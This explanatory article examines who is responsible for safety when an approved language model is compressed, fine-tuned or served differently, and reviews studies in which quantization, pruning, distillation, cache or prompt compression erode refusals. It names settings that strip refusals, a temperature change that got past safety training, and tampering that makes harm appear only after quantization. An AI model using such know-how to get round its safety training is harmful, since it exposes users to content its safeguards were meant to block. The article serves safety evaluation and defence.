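# Who is responsible for safety when an AI model is compressed or fine-tuned after approval

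## From the tested model to the model in use

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for dangerous behaviour before release, but users often get a different version. Engineers compress the model so that it runs on fewer chips, customers train it further on their own data, and other companies run copies of it on their own servers. Any of these changes can alter how the model responds to a harmful request, and they usually happen after the testers have judged the model safe. This leaves open who must check the changed version and who is responsible for the result if nobody does.

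### What a safety approval covers

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit in a network of simple processing units influences the next. Together, the weights determine what text the model produces for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two main stages of training, the process that adjusts the weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Safety training is part of post-training. For example, the developer rewards the model for declining requests for help with a weapon, and the weights shift until it mostly declines. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same list of numbers as the model's knowledge of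 grammar and chemistry, so changing those numbers can also change what the model refuses.

Safety tests measure how well this has worked. A common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Other tests examine what the model could do for a determined attacker, or have people search for prompts that get around its training. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, including biological and cyber risk, harmful requests, and the model's behaviour when it acts on its own with tools. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. Outside testers also examined versions of the model, and their findings informed the decision to launch.

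Safety approval, or sign-off, is the decision to release a model after testing, made by someone with the authority to do so. The approved model is the exact version and configuration that was tested. Configuration matters as much as weights here. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic therefore states which of the two it used in each test. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation) includes safety instructions. Someone who used the same weights without that prompt would have a model that handles such requests slightly less well.

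An approval therefore covers less than the phrase "the model is safe" suggests. Some developers support an approval with a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. If the context changes, the argument may need revision.

Developers have long known that the version they test can differ from the version they ship. In its *GPT-4.5 System Card* of February 2025, OpenAI warned that figures for the model in production might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. A few months earlier, in the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI had included results from a "near-final" checkpoint, a saved state of the weights from late in training. It then trained the model a little more to improve how it followed instructions and formats. In the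 card's *Scope of testing* section, OpenAI said it had determined that the earlier results still applied. That may well have been correct, but it matters more for responsibility that somebody at OpenAI considered the question and published an answer.

### How a model changes after approval

Any version that someone makes from the approved model is a derived build. Quantization is probably the most routine way to make one. It stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits, according to Mistral AI's documentation, which leaves room for up to 65,536 different values per weight. Four bits leave room for 16. A simple quantizer takes a small group of weights, picks a step size $s$ for the group, and replaces each weight $w$ with a whole number between −8 and 7:

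$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

When the model runs, $s \cdot q$ replaces $w$. With a step of 0.06, a weight of 0.42 is stored as 7 and restored exactly, while a weight of −0.13 is stored as −2 and restored as −0.12. Billions of such small errors add up to a slightly different model. More elaborate methods use a sample of text to decide where precision matters most. The computer scientist Emilio Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that engineers choose this sample to preserve the model's abilities, and that it contains no signal about bias.

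The reason to compress a model is to save memory, which also makes the model faster and cheaper to run. Most of the time spent generating text goes to fetching weights from memory, so halving their size roughly doubles the speed, according to the explainer *Quantization*. The freed space also lets more people use the same chip at once.

Pruning also shrinks a model, by removing weights or whole parts of the network that seem to contribute little. How much a part seems to contribute depends on what the engineers measure. If their sample inputs include no harmful requests, a part that matters mainly for refusing such requests can seem unimportant.

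Distillation goes further and trains another model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have produced capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The new model has its own weights and learns from the stronger one only what the examples show, so it does not learn to refuse requests from examples that contain no refusals.

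Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to suit a particular use, such as medical letters or a company's own code. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites estimates that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, which explains why so many organizations adapt somebody else's model instead of building one. The paper also cites experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

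Changing the serving settings does not change the model's weights. These settings include the system prompt, the filters that screen requests and answers, the tools the model can use and how much it reasons before answering. Operators adjust them to save money, speed up replies or reduce false alarms. A build with new settings still counts as a derived build because the tests were run on a particular configuration.

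### One model in four versions

If a developer tests and approves a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the file takes up 140 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) does this calculation for a real model of that size and compares the result with the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Two chips can hold the weights, but a running model also needs working space. A sizing rule from the computer maker Lenovo adds 20 per cent for this, which brings the total to 168 GB and requires a third chip. At 4 bits per weight, the weights take up 35 GB, or 42 GB with the same allowance, so the model fits on one chip.

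Needing one chip instead of three is a strong commercial reason to use the 4-bit build, so the developer's serving team, the engineers who run the model for users, ships it. A hospital group then uses the developer's fine-tuning service to train the model on its patient letters, and the service runs the result at 4 bits. The developer has also published the 16-bit weights for anyone to download. An outside host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it, compresses those weights with its own method and charges less than the developer. Four versions now exist, very likely under the same name, and the safety tests ran on only one of them.

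| Step | Who acts | What they optimize | What they can see of the safety tests | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at 16 bits | The developer's safety team and the executives who sign off | An acceptable level of risk at launch | Everything | The executives who sign off |
| Compression to 4 bits | The developer's serving team | Cost per answer, speed, number of users per chip | The final report; the test sets and thresholds if they ask | The same executives, if someone tells them |
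| Fine-tuning | The hospital group (a modifier: someone who changes a model that another party made) | Accuracy on its own letters | The published system card | The hospital's management; the developer, by withdrawing access |
| Second compression | The outside host | Price and speed against rival hosts | The published system card | The host's management; the developer only through its licence, and late |

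Of the three groups that change the model, the serving team is in the best position to check safety, because it works for the company that owns the tests and can ask for them. It also has a reason not to ask, because it already checks whether the 4-bit build answers questions and summarizes documents as well as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) identifies the temptation to treat stable quality scores as evidence that safety held too. Safety can decline even when those scores don't. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), refusals fell by 3.6 to 4.7 percentage points at 4 bits, depending on how the researchers counted them. A drop of that size is easy to dismiss as noise. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint,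 the software around the model and the test run. To tell a real decline from noise, someone has to run the same questions on both versions, and the serving team may not think of that as its job.

The people who can stop a release also need a chance to object to later changes. Some developers require a model to pass a safety evaluation before it can be used. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developer intends, that can block even the company's internal use. Such an evaluation protects against later changes only if the changed build has to pass it again. In the example, the executives could halt the 4-bit release with one email, but nothing prompts them to send it because, as they see it, the model was released weeks ago.

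The hospital knows what data it used and what its doctors will ask, while the developer knows how the model's safety training worked and where it was weak. Williams and colleagues call this arrangement "distributed responsibility" and warn that a modifier with partial access may degrade a safeguard without noticing, and that the developer cannot foresee every modification its customers will make. The hospital's build also combines fine-tuning with 4-bit compression. Even if the serving team had tested the 4-bit compression and the hospital had tested its fine-tuning at 16 bits, neither would have tested the two together.

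The outside host has the least information to work with. It never dealt with the developer's safety team and may have no contract beyond the licence on a download page. It also lacks any safeguards the developer had placed around the weights. OpenAI, for example, monitors all use of Astra with tools by outside customers for signs of misaligned behaviour, but such monitoring runs on the developer's servers and does not come with a downloaded file. Downloads, though only a rough proxy for use, suggest that this second compression by outsiders is not rare. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups devoted to repackaging models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Among the most popular models, the share of downloads that went to quantized ones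 rose from 1.1 per cent in 2023 to 12.2 per cent in 2025.

### Work, accountability and liability

Suppose the 4-bit build gives a user instructions for making a poison that the 16-bit model would have refused to give. Asking who is responsible could mean at least three things. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes responsibility, accountability and liability in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of its principles for AI. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and the word has both legal and moral senses. Accountability is the expectation that an organization or person can explain their decisions and, after a bad outcome, will act to bring about a better one. Liability means adverse legal consequences.

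"Responsibility" has several meanings, so it is clearer to say who did the work when we mean causal responsibility. An engineer on the serving team did the work of compressing the model. Accountability is the duty to answer for the result. It might fall to the head of that team, to the executives who signed off on the 16-bit version, or to nobody in particular if the company never settled it. Liability depends on the law and the facts, and a court could hold the company as a whole liable without asking which team skipped the test. A company can also delegate testing to a contractor and remain accountable for whether it happened.

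A responsibility gap is a situation in which a harm was avoidable but no single party had the duty, the knowledge and the authority to prevent it. In the example of the 4-bit build, both teams did their assigned jobs. The serving team knew that the weights had changed and had the authority to hold the build back, but it had no duty to repeat the safety tests. The safety team had a duty to test models before launch, but no one had told it that a new version existed. A responsibility gap differs from plain negligence, where one party has all three and fails to act, and from bad luck, where no reasonable test would have caught the problem.

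It is unclear how often these gaps lead to real injury. Writing in March 2025 about modifications by outside parties, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm "surprisingly scarce" and suggested that this might be partly because harms are hard to trace to a modification. That explanation is plausible, but cases would also be scarce if most modifications did little damage.

The OECD holds that those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable according to their roles and the context. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a model passes from one party to another. The serving team's role is to serve the model and the hospital's is to care for patients, so neither has to check whether an earlier approval still holds after a change unless someone adds that duty to its role. People also disagree about how much checking a change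 needs. Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the exact version tested, which would mean fresh evidence for every derived build. OpenAI's handling of o1 implies a looser rule, under which a competent person may decide that old results apply to a slightly different model. A developer that changes its serving settings every week would struggle to follow the strict rule, and the loose one works only if such a person exists and hears about the change. It remains unclear whose job it is to find out whether the approval still holds for the 4-bit build, the hospital's version and the host's copy.

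## What compression does to safety behaviour

Whether an approval still holds for a compressed build depends on how much compression changed the model's behaviour, and researchers who have measured this disagree. Some have found that 4-bit models refuse harmful requests about as often as their 16-bit versions. Others have found builds that lost most of their refusals but still scored well on quality. The models, compression methods and ways of counting a refusal differ between these studies, and each difference affects the result.

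### How rounding can damage refusals

Before a program can round a group of weights to multiples of a step size $s$, it has to choose $s$. A common rule divides the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign, by the largest whole number available at $b$ bits:

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

At 4 bits the largest whole number is 7, so if the largest weight in the group is 0.35, the step is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 equals 2.4 steps, so the program stores 2 and the model runs with 0.10. At 8 bits the largest whole number is 127, so the step shrinks to about 0.0028 and the model runs with about 0.121 for the same weight.

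One unusually large weight, or outlier, makes rounding less accurate for the whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 1.40, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.20. The weight of 0.12 would round to 0.20, and every weight smaller than 0.10 would round to zero.

Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, try to limit such damage with calibration data, a sample of text that the program runs through the model. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for errors in those it has. AWQ uses the sample to find the weights that matter most and protects them. Roughly speaking, both look for rounded weights $\hat{W}$ that keep this error small:

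$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$$

Here $W$ stands for the original weights and $X$ for the signals that the calibration text produces inside the model. As with pruning, if the calibration text contains no harmful requests, the program can badly round the weights that matter mainly for refusing them and hardly increase the error.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* found that the network units that react most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this extra error did not predict which builds stopped refusing. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) changed the calibration data to improve reasoning rather than refusals. When they replaced general web text with maths and science questions, a pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B went from 36.9 to 55 per cent on school maths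 problems, but quantized models showed no significant gain. Calibration data clearly matters for pruning, but for quantization it is only a plausible part of the explanation.

### Why the studies of refusals disagree

The most reassuring results come from Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. A panel of six AI models judged about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations. At 4 bits, seven of the nine models gave in to attacks no more often than at 16 bits. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, which gave in to 18.5 per cent of attacks at 16 bits and 36.0 per cent at 4 bits.

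By contrast, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* found that compression can sharply reduce a model's refusals with little or no loss in its quality scores. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models in four families. Eleven were 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. Most of the others used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at seven levels of compression. The study searched for builds whose refusal rate dropped by at least ten percentage points while quality scores improved or fell by no more than two. Nine builds met both criteria, with refusal rates falling by 12 to 68 points, and a tenth build narrowly missed the quality threshold. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B compressed with GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its main text-quality score rose by 8.

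Model size explains some of the difference. The three largest losses, between 55 and 68 points, all occurred in two very small models, Phi-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Mistral-7B lost 12 to 16 points with the same methods. The study tested nothing larger than the 7-billion-parameter class. Prasad and Pal also found that the damage was concentrated in a small model that already refused poorly before compression.

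The compression method also matters, even at the same labelled number of bits. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds lost refusals while keeping their quality, but none of the 22 GGUF builds labelled 4-bit or higher did. Part of the difference comes from the labels, which can understate the number of bits used. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) measured the files and found that a build of Qwen3.6-27B labelled 4-bit averaged 5.2 bits per weight, because some parts stay at higher precision. The method doesn't explain everything, though, since Prasad and Pal made their 4-bit builds with AWQ and saw little harm.

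The two studies also used different measures, since Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks and the 51-build comparison counted refusals. A model that replies to a harmful request with confused or useless text has failed to refuse, but a judge may not call that a successful attack. The effect of compression also depends on the type of attack. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) cites earlier work in which quantization made models harder to break with attacks developed on other models but easier to break with direct attacks.

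Methods for judging whether a model refused can disagree by more than the effect under study. For one build of Mistral-7B, a search for typical refusal phrases and an AI judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. To check its main result, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* had a second AI model relabel 11,470 answers. The two AI judges agreed on 89.9 per cent of them, and all ten builds flagged as suspect were still flagged under the second judge's labels. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one judge, but no human checked the labels, so both judges may have made the same mistakes.

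Chance also affects whether a model refuses a request. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1 per cent at temperature 0 to 23.6 per cent at temperature 1. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past the safety training of Llama 2 7B. Prasad and Pal consider temperature a larger risk than quantization, and found that the two did not systematically make each other worse. Interpreting a drop of 3.6 to 4.7 points, like the one that *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reported, therefore requires repeated runs, though interpreting a drop of 60 points does not.

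Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. That is a fair starting expectation, but it doesn't justify skipping the test, because two of their nine models got worse at 4 bits and quality scores would not reliably have shown which. In the 51-build comparison, the relationship between quality and safety changed direction between models for all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. Quality and safety fell together in some models, while in others one rose as the other fell.

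#### A cheap screen for suspect builds

A serving team with dozens of builds may still want to know which to test first. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* proposes the Refusal Template Stability Index, which relies on the fact that models tend to refuse in stock phrases. When refusals start to fail, the openings of the answers become more varied and the remaining refusals grow longer. The index combines four such changes between the original and the compressed build:

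$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i(\Delta f_i)$$

Each $\Delta f_i$ is the change in one feature: the share of answers with the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, or the average length of refusals. The function $\phi_i$ scales the size of each change to between 0 and 1, and the weight $w_i$ is larger for features that track lost refusals closely.

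With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten suspect builds for full safety testing and put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group, which would halve the testing work. However, the index's weights and cutoff come from the same 45 builds. The result held when the researcher left out one build at a time and recalculated, but every build still came from the same six models. Ten suspect builds is also a small sample, and catching all ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 72 per cent. Counting distinct openings alone would have caught nine of them. A team could use the index to decide which builds to test first, after recalibrating it on its own models, but a low score does not show that a build is safe.

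### Changes that averages hide

Compression can change many of a model's individual answers without changing its average score. If 100 biased answers become unbiased and another 100 unbiased answers become biased, the bias score stays the same. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found this pattern across 50 quantized models and 13 sets of questions. On one set of multi-turn conversations, 21 per cent of answers flipped between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the average. On two multiple-choice sets, 13 to 14 per cent flipped.

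The multiple-choice figures are more reliable because they need no judge. For the open-ended answers, the researchers used Llama Guard 3, a model that labels harmful text. On some sets, only 40 to 55 per cent of the changes it flagged were real, so they treat those flip rates as upper limits.

Flips happen mostly where the model rated two answers as nearly equal before compression, because a small change in the weights can then reverse their order. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. Using fewer bits also caused more disruption. Simple 8-bit rounding significantly shifted about 2 per cent of the overall bias scores, compared with 9 to 13 per cent for the 4-bit methods.

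These flips can harm one group of people while helping another. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 per cent, while those about men rose by 7 per cent. In single builds of different models, the largest fall was 14.1 per cent and the largest rise was 18.6 per cent. Compression also changed how the models ranked. Qwen 2.5 3B ranked fifth for low bias in the multi-turn conversations before quantization and first after simple 4-bit rounding. A customer who picks the least biased model from 16-bit tests may find that it is no longer the least biased at 4 bits.

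Compression can also increase one kind of harm while reducing another. According to Ferrara's summary of *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping in generated text but reduced toxic language. Al Hakim and colleagues tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that it deteriorated most outside English, so a developer that tests safety only in English would miss the largest declines.

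Ferrara also argues that the standard tests use the wrong sort of question. He compressed Qwen3.6-27B in steps down to about one bit per weight. At every step it refused about 98 per cent of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97 per cent of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. He then asked open questions that invite a stereotype without requesting one. In one example, someone organizing workshops in Lisbon and Havana asks whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city. An AI judge from another company found a stereotype in roughly a quarter of the answers.

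It is less clear that compression caused the stereotyping. The independent judge's rate rose only slightly, from 23.8 per cent for the 4-bit build to 26.6 per cent for the 1-bit build. The rate from a smaller judge in the same family as the tested model rose steadily, but only from 4.2 to 7.8 per cent. In five other model families the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Ferrara therefore calls the rise provisional. Much of the bias may have been there before compression, in which case the standard tests would have missed it in the approved model too. He has, however, firmly shown that a build can pass the usual short tests and still produce stereotypes in ordinary conversation.

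Asking the models to reason before answering roughly halved the stereotypes in Qwen's output but made no difference with Google's Gemma, so a remedy that works on one model needs testing again on others.

### Compressing the model's working memory

While a model generates text, it keeps numbers called keys and values as a working memory of every token (a word or part of a word) it has read or written. In long conversations, this key-value cache can take up most of the memory in use, so serving software often stores it with fewer bits. This doesn't change the model's weights, so comparing the model file with the approved one would show no difference.

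Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested cache compression on 11 models with between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters. They used 1,894 prompts to measure the share of refusals with a 16-bit cache that became answers when the cache was compressed. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.8 per cent. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 per cent at 3 bits but 91.8 per cent at 2 bits. No single setting kept the cache small and was safe for every model.

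Engineers usually check a compressed cache with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3 per cent at 4 bits, so it would have passed this check. Qwen's perplexity rose about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, which any quality check would have caught.

Simulations can also underestimate the loss of refusals. Qwen lost 0.2 per cent of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, it lost 7.1 per cent with one 8-bit format and 30.3 per cent with another, so a serving team that chose 8 bits as the cautious option could have lost almost a third of the refusals. These formats use some of their eight bits for the range of numbers they can represent, which leaves fewer for precision.

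Refusals can disappear before general ability does. Earlier research found that refusal depends on a small number of directions in a model's internal signals. Perplexity reflects the signals as a whole, so damage to only a few directions barely changes it. Outliers can cause this damage when all the channels, or positions, in the cache share one step size, because the channel with the widest range sets it. If the refusal signal is in channels with small values, rounding can erase it, just as the weights below 0.10 became zero in the example above.

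To find out whether this is what went wrong in a given model, Xu and colleagues compress the most sensitive layer twice, once with a shared step and once with a separate step for each channel, and compare the refusals lost:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with separate steps}}{\text{refusals lost with a shared step}}$$

If the model loses 20 per cent of its refusals with a shared step and 2 per cent with separate steps, the result is 0.9, and finer steps should fix most of the problem. A result near zero means finer steps won't help, and the engineers should keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits instead. This comparison needs as few as 20 prompts, and the full procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics chip.

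*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by the same researchers, attributes the differences between models to their training after pre-training rather than to their architecture. If this is right, a cache setting that was safe for one version of a model may not be safe for the next, even when both have the same architecture.

Besides a falling refusal rate, a rise in refusals of harmless requests is a warning sign. With a 2-bit cache, the 9-billion-parameter model Yi-1.5 complied with 54.9 per cent of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. Over the same set of prompts, its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0 to 85.2 per cent. The model had largely lost the ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones, which a count of total refusals could easily hide.

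### Pruning and distillation

Von Rad and colleagues compared pruning, quantization and distillation on the same two models. They scored each compressed version relative to its original, which they set at 100. Their safety score combines how well a model resists attacks, refuses misuse and avoids needless refusals.

| Compression | Llama 3.1 8B: knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B: safety | Qwen 2.5 7B: knowledge | Qwen 2.5 7B: safety |
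|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 83.7 | 100.7 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| Pruning half the weights (SparseGPT) | 85.5 | 100.9 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 99.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 99.9 | 84.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| 8-bit quantization (SmoothQuant) | 97.2 | 101.9 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| Distillation (Minitron-Width for Llama, Low-Rank Clone for Qwen) | 95.1 | 84.2 | 91.9 | 71.9 |

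Pruning left Llama's safety score intact but lowered Qwen's by almost a quarter, although Qwen kept more of its knowledge. GPTQ preserved nearly all the knowledge in both models but reduced safety in both. Across all 17 combinations of model and method, retained performance and retained safety were practically uncorrelated (−0.04). Seventeen combinations from two models are weak evidence for a general law, but the result agrees with the 51-build comparison, which used other models and tests.

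Distillation produced the lowest safety score in the table for both models, although on Llama it was almost level with GPTQ. The smaller model did not recover all of the safety behaviour, even though in these experiments it began as a cut-down version of the original and was then trained on the original's outputs.

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested how pruning affects stereotyping by asking three models 12,148 questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, so "unknown" was always correct. When they removed half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda, a method that uses calibration data to keep the important ones, perplexity rose by 3.5 per cent and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28 to 52 per cent. Wanda was more dangerous than removing weights at random because its pruned models still looked usable, while random removal damaged the models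 too badly for anyone to release them.

At that level, however, the two models other than Mistral gave about as many stereotyped answers as before. At 70 per cent pruning, each model gave at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts to between 47 and 59 per cent of the questions it had previously always answered without one. But perplexity had also risen sharply in all three models by then, so a routine quality check would probably have stopped those builds.

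Companies also have little commercial reason to ship models with individual weights removed in this way. Rath and Maliakkal measured no saving in storage or response time on an Apple computer, because the removed weights were stored as zeros, which still took up space. Von Rad and colleagues found that pruning made models noticeably faster on a data-centre chip only when the zeros followed a regular pattern that the hardware could exploit. Quantization and distillation are therefore more pressing concerns for a safety team.

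### Compressed prompts and shorter reasoning

Operators can also save money by compressing what goes into the model. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) used a separate encoder to turn each request into a compact set of numbers before passing it to the model. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 62.8 to 10.9 per cent in Mistral-7B and, with a different encoder, from 96.2 to 36.5 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The compressed request kept its meaning but no longer triggered the refusal. This was a deliberately hard test, since such systems normally compress long documents and leave the user's question as ordinary text. The losses in everyday use may therefore be much smaller.

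Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and operators pay for every word. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to shorten this reasoning. Training Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly with a method called L1 reduced its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8 to about 58 per cent, even as its multilingual scores improved. Adding "Be concise." to the system prompt, which few teams would think of as a change that could affect safety, reduced the rate to 63.0 per cent. However, the same instruction also made the model slightly less likely to complete harmful tasks with tools.

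### Protecting and restoring safety behaviour

The simplest protection is to compress less. Hua and colleagues recommend using 8 bits rather than 4 where possible, and the GGUF results support this for weights. But the vLLM results show that 8 bits can still be too few for a cache.

A more selective approach leaves only the weights that matter for safety at full precision. Al Hakim and colleagues give every weight a score for safety and another for fairness, each of the form

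$$\mathrm{score}(\theta) = I_{\mathrm{target}}(\theta) - \beta \cdot I_{\mathrm{general}}(\theta)$$

where $I$ measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in the weight $\theta$. The first term uses examples about safety or fairness, the second uses general text, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. They add the two scores, keep the top-ranked weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. This directly addresses the gap in the calibration data, since somebody now tells the program which behaviour to preserve. They report that it reduces the damage to both safety and fairness without retraining.

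Other methods build the repair into quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds an alignment term to the error the quantizer minimizes, and *Q-realign* (2026) restores alignment during quantization. *Q-resafe* instead repairs the model after quantization, with further safety training.

For the cache, Xu and colleagues chose a remedy for each model from their diagnosis and measured the gain:

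| Model | Bits in the cache | Refusals lost, no remedy | Remedy | Refusals lost, with remedy | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | First two layers at 16 bits | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | Separate steps for groups of 64 channels | 2.7% | about 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | Separate steps for groups of 64 channels | 7.6% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% | 47% |
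| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | Separate steps for groups of 64 channels | 7.3% | about 3% |

For most models these are large gains with little overhead, and they slow the model by less than 1 per cent. But the wrong remedy does almost nothing. With separate steps for groups of channels, Qwen would still have lost 88.2 per cent of its refusals. More protection isn't always better, since keeping Qwen's first four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping only the first two. Even with a remedy, Mistral still lost about half as many refusals as it did without one.

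Researchers have also found ways to limit the loss of safety when prompts are compressed or reasoning is shortened. Nguyen and Lin add a refusal signal to the compressed request whenever a small classifier detects harmful intent, which restores refusals to near their original level. Zeng and colleagues trained models to reason both briefly and safely. Their method shortened the reasoning by 19.3 per cent, and the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that were safe fell to 65.0 per cent instead of 58.

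A repaired model is another derived build, and its makers have usually tested the repair only on the kinds of harm they had in mind. Al Hakim and colleagues, for example, identify safety-critical weights using AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that many of these studies also use as a test. A build that does well on AdvBench may do worse on requests outside it. Someone can also tamper with a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, which is another reason to test the compressed build itself.

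### From small open models to commercial ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that anyone can download, because a proper comparison needs both the original and the compressed version. For most commercial models, outsiders can use only the version the company serves. Many of the models tested are also small. The 51-build comparison tested models only up to the 7-billion-parameter class, Hua and colleagues up to 14 billion parameters and Ferrara up to 31 billion.

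Larger models may stay safer under compression, but the evidence is mixed. In the cache audit, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was safe at 4 bits, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was not. But Qwen-2.5-72B, the largest model in the audit, lost 98.4 per cent of its refusals at 2 bits, and Hua and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size in their tests of bias. Von Rad and colleagues found that larger models generally keep more of their abilities under compression, but in their data the amount of ability a model kept did not predict how safe it remained.

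Leading commercial models also tend to have filters that work separately from the model's weights and more thorough safety training, which Prasad and Pal's results suggest helps. A 60-point drop in such a model seems unlikely, and its developer would probably notice. Outsiders would find it harder to rule out a loss of a few points, which could matter for a service that answers millions of people.

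The evidence applies much more directly to outside hosts and to customers who adapt open models, because they often use the same model families, compression methods and serving software as these studies. A host that runs Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with an 8-bit cache may be using the setup in which the model lost 30.3 per cent of its refusals.

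## How responsibility is lost between teams

A retest would catch many of these losses, and the developer in the 70-billion-parameter example already has the test questions. If the build still reaches users untested, the most likely reason is that running the test was nobody's job. Philosophers and researchers who study organizations explain such failures in two ways, only one of which fits this case well.

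### Unpredictable machines and many hands

The phrase "responsibility gap" goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose to act otherwise. Matthias argues that this condition can fail when machines learn. In one of his examples, an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which costs the company a lot of money. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

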